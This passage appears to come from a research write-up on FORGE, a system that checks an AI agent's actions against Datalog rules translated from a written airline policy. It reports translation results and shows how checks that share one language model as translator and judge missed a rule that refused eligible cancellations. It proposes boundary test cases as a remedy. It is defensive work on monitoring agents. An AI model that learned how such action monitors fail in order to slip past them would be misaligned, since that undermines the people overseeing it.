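Palumbo and colleagues went further and labelled each recorded decision as allowed or forbidden. Their system, FORGE, checks an agent's actions against rules in Datalog, a logical language originally developed for databases. A language model can translate a written policy into these rules, and the translation then has to pass several checks:

- The system splits the policy into numbered requirements, and every Datalog rule names the requirement it comes from. A requirement without a rule, or a rule without a requirement, shows up at once.
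- A language model describes each rule in English without seeing the original text, and then compares the description with the requirement.
- The system compares the translation's assumptions about the data, such as who sent a message, with recorded conversations.
- A language model reads the policy and judges each action in a set of recorded conversations. The system revises the rules until they agree with every judgement, apart from any that turn out to be labelling errors.

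The researchers translated an airline's policy five times in this way, using recordings of ten tasks. They then ran an agent under each translation on three other tasks, with five attempts at each. A policy that they had written by hand let the agent complete all 15 attempts. The translations led to these results:

| Translation | Task 8 | Task 43 | Task 47 | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
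| 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.933 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.667 |

Five more translations from an earlier version of the system brought the lowest share down to 0.533. All ten translations had agreed with the judge on every recorded decision.

Seven of the eight failures in the table were cancellations in task 43 that the rules should have allowed. The airline lets customers cancel on any of several grounds, which amount to this:

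```
allow cancellation if the customer has confirmed and
    the booking is in business class
    or the customer booked within the last 24 hours
    or the airline cancelled the flight
    or (the customer is insured and has a covered reason)
```

A covered reason, such as illness, matters only on the last line. The faulty translations required a covered reason for every cancellation, or required the customer's most recent message to contain the confirmation. The code that recognises reasons also failed to recognise the customer's wording in task 43. It failed under the hand-written policy too, but did no harm there because that policy treats a covered reason as only one of several grounds for cancelling.

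None of the checks revealed this. The faulty rule named a real requirement, so tracing the clauses found nothing missing, and the English description evidently raised no alarm either. The recordings contained only three attempts to cancel, and the judge had labelled all three as violations:

| Attempt to cancel | Judge | Correct rule | Rule that refuses every cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had not checked eligibility | violation | refuses | refuses |
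| Customer had not confirmed | violation | refuses | refuses |
| Customer had not confirmed | violation | refuses | refuses |
| Eligible and confirmed (never recorded) | – | allows | refuses |

A rule that rejects every cancellation gives the same verdicts as a correct one on the three recorded attempts. The system stopped revising the faulty rule because no recorded case contradicted it. More recordings of the same kind would not have helped.

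The judge also used the same language model as the translator. If both had misread the policy in the same way, they would have agreed even about an eligible customer.

### Permitted actions close to the boundary

A test shows that a rule is too strong when the rule refuses an action that the author permits. The useful actions to test are permitted ones that would be forbidden if one fact were different, because these are the actions that an extra or misplaced condition blocks. Most permitted actions don't help, such as looking up a flight's status, which doesn't test the cancellation rule.

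For the airline's cancellation clause, seven cases are enough to test each ground separately. In all of them, the customer has not yet flown, and has confirmed the cancellation unless the table says otherwise:

| Booking and reason | Policy | Rule that always requires a covered reason |
|---|---|---|
| Business class, uninsured, change of plans | allows | refuses |
| Economy, uninsured, booked 10 hours ago, change of plans | allows | refuses |
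| Economy, uninsured, airline cancelled the flight | allows | refuses |
| Economy, insured, booked last month, ill | allows | allows |
| Economy, insured, booked last month, change of plans | refuses | refuses |
| Economy, uninsured, booked last month, ill | refuses | refuses |
| Economy, booked 10 hours ago, ill, not confirmed | refuses | refuses |

The faulty rule gives the right verdict in every forbidden case and is wrong in only three of the permitted ones. The forbidden cases are still needed because they reveal rules that are too weak. A rule that let insured customers cancel for any reason would pass all four permitted cases but fail the fifth case, which is forbidden.

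Recordings of an agent's ordinary work are a poor source of such cases because they contain many routine actions and few that lie just inside a limit. Somebody has to construct the cases, one for each condition in the policy. A language model can suggest the situations, but a person who knows the policy should supply the verdicts. If the model applied the policy as though every cancellation needed a covered reason, it would mark the first three cases as refusals, and with those verdicts the faulty rule would pass all seven.
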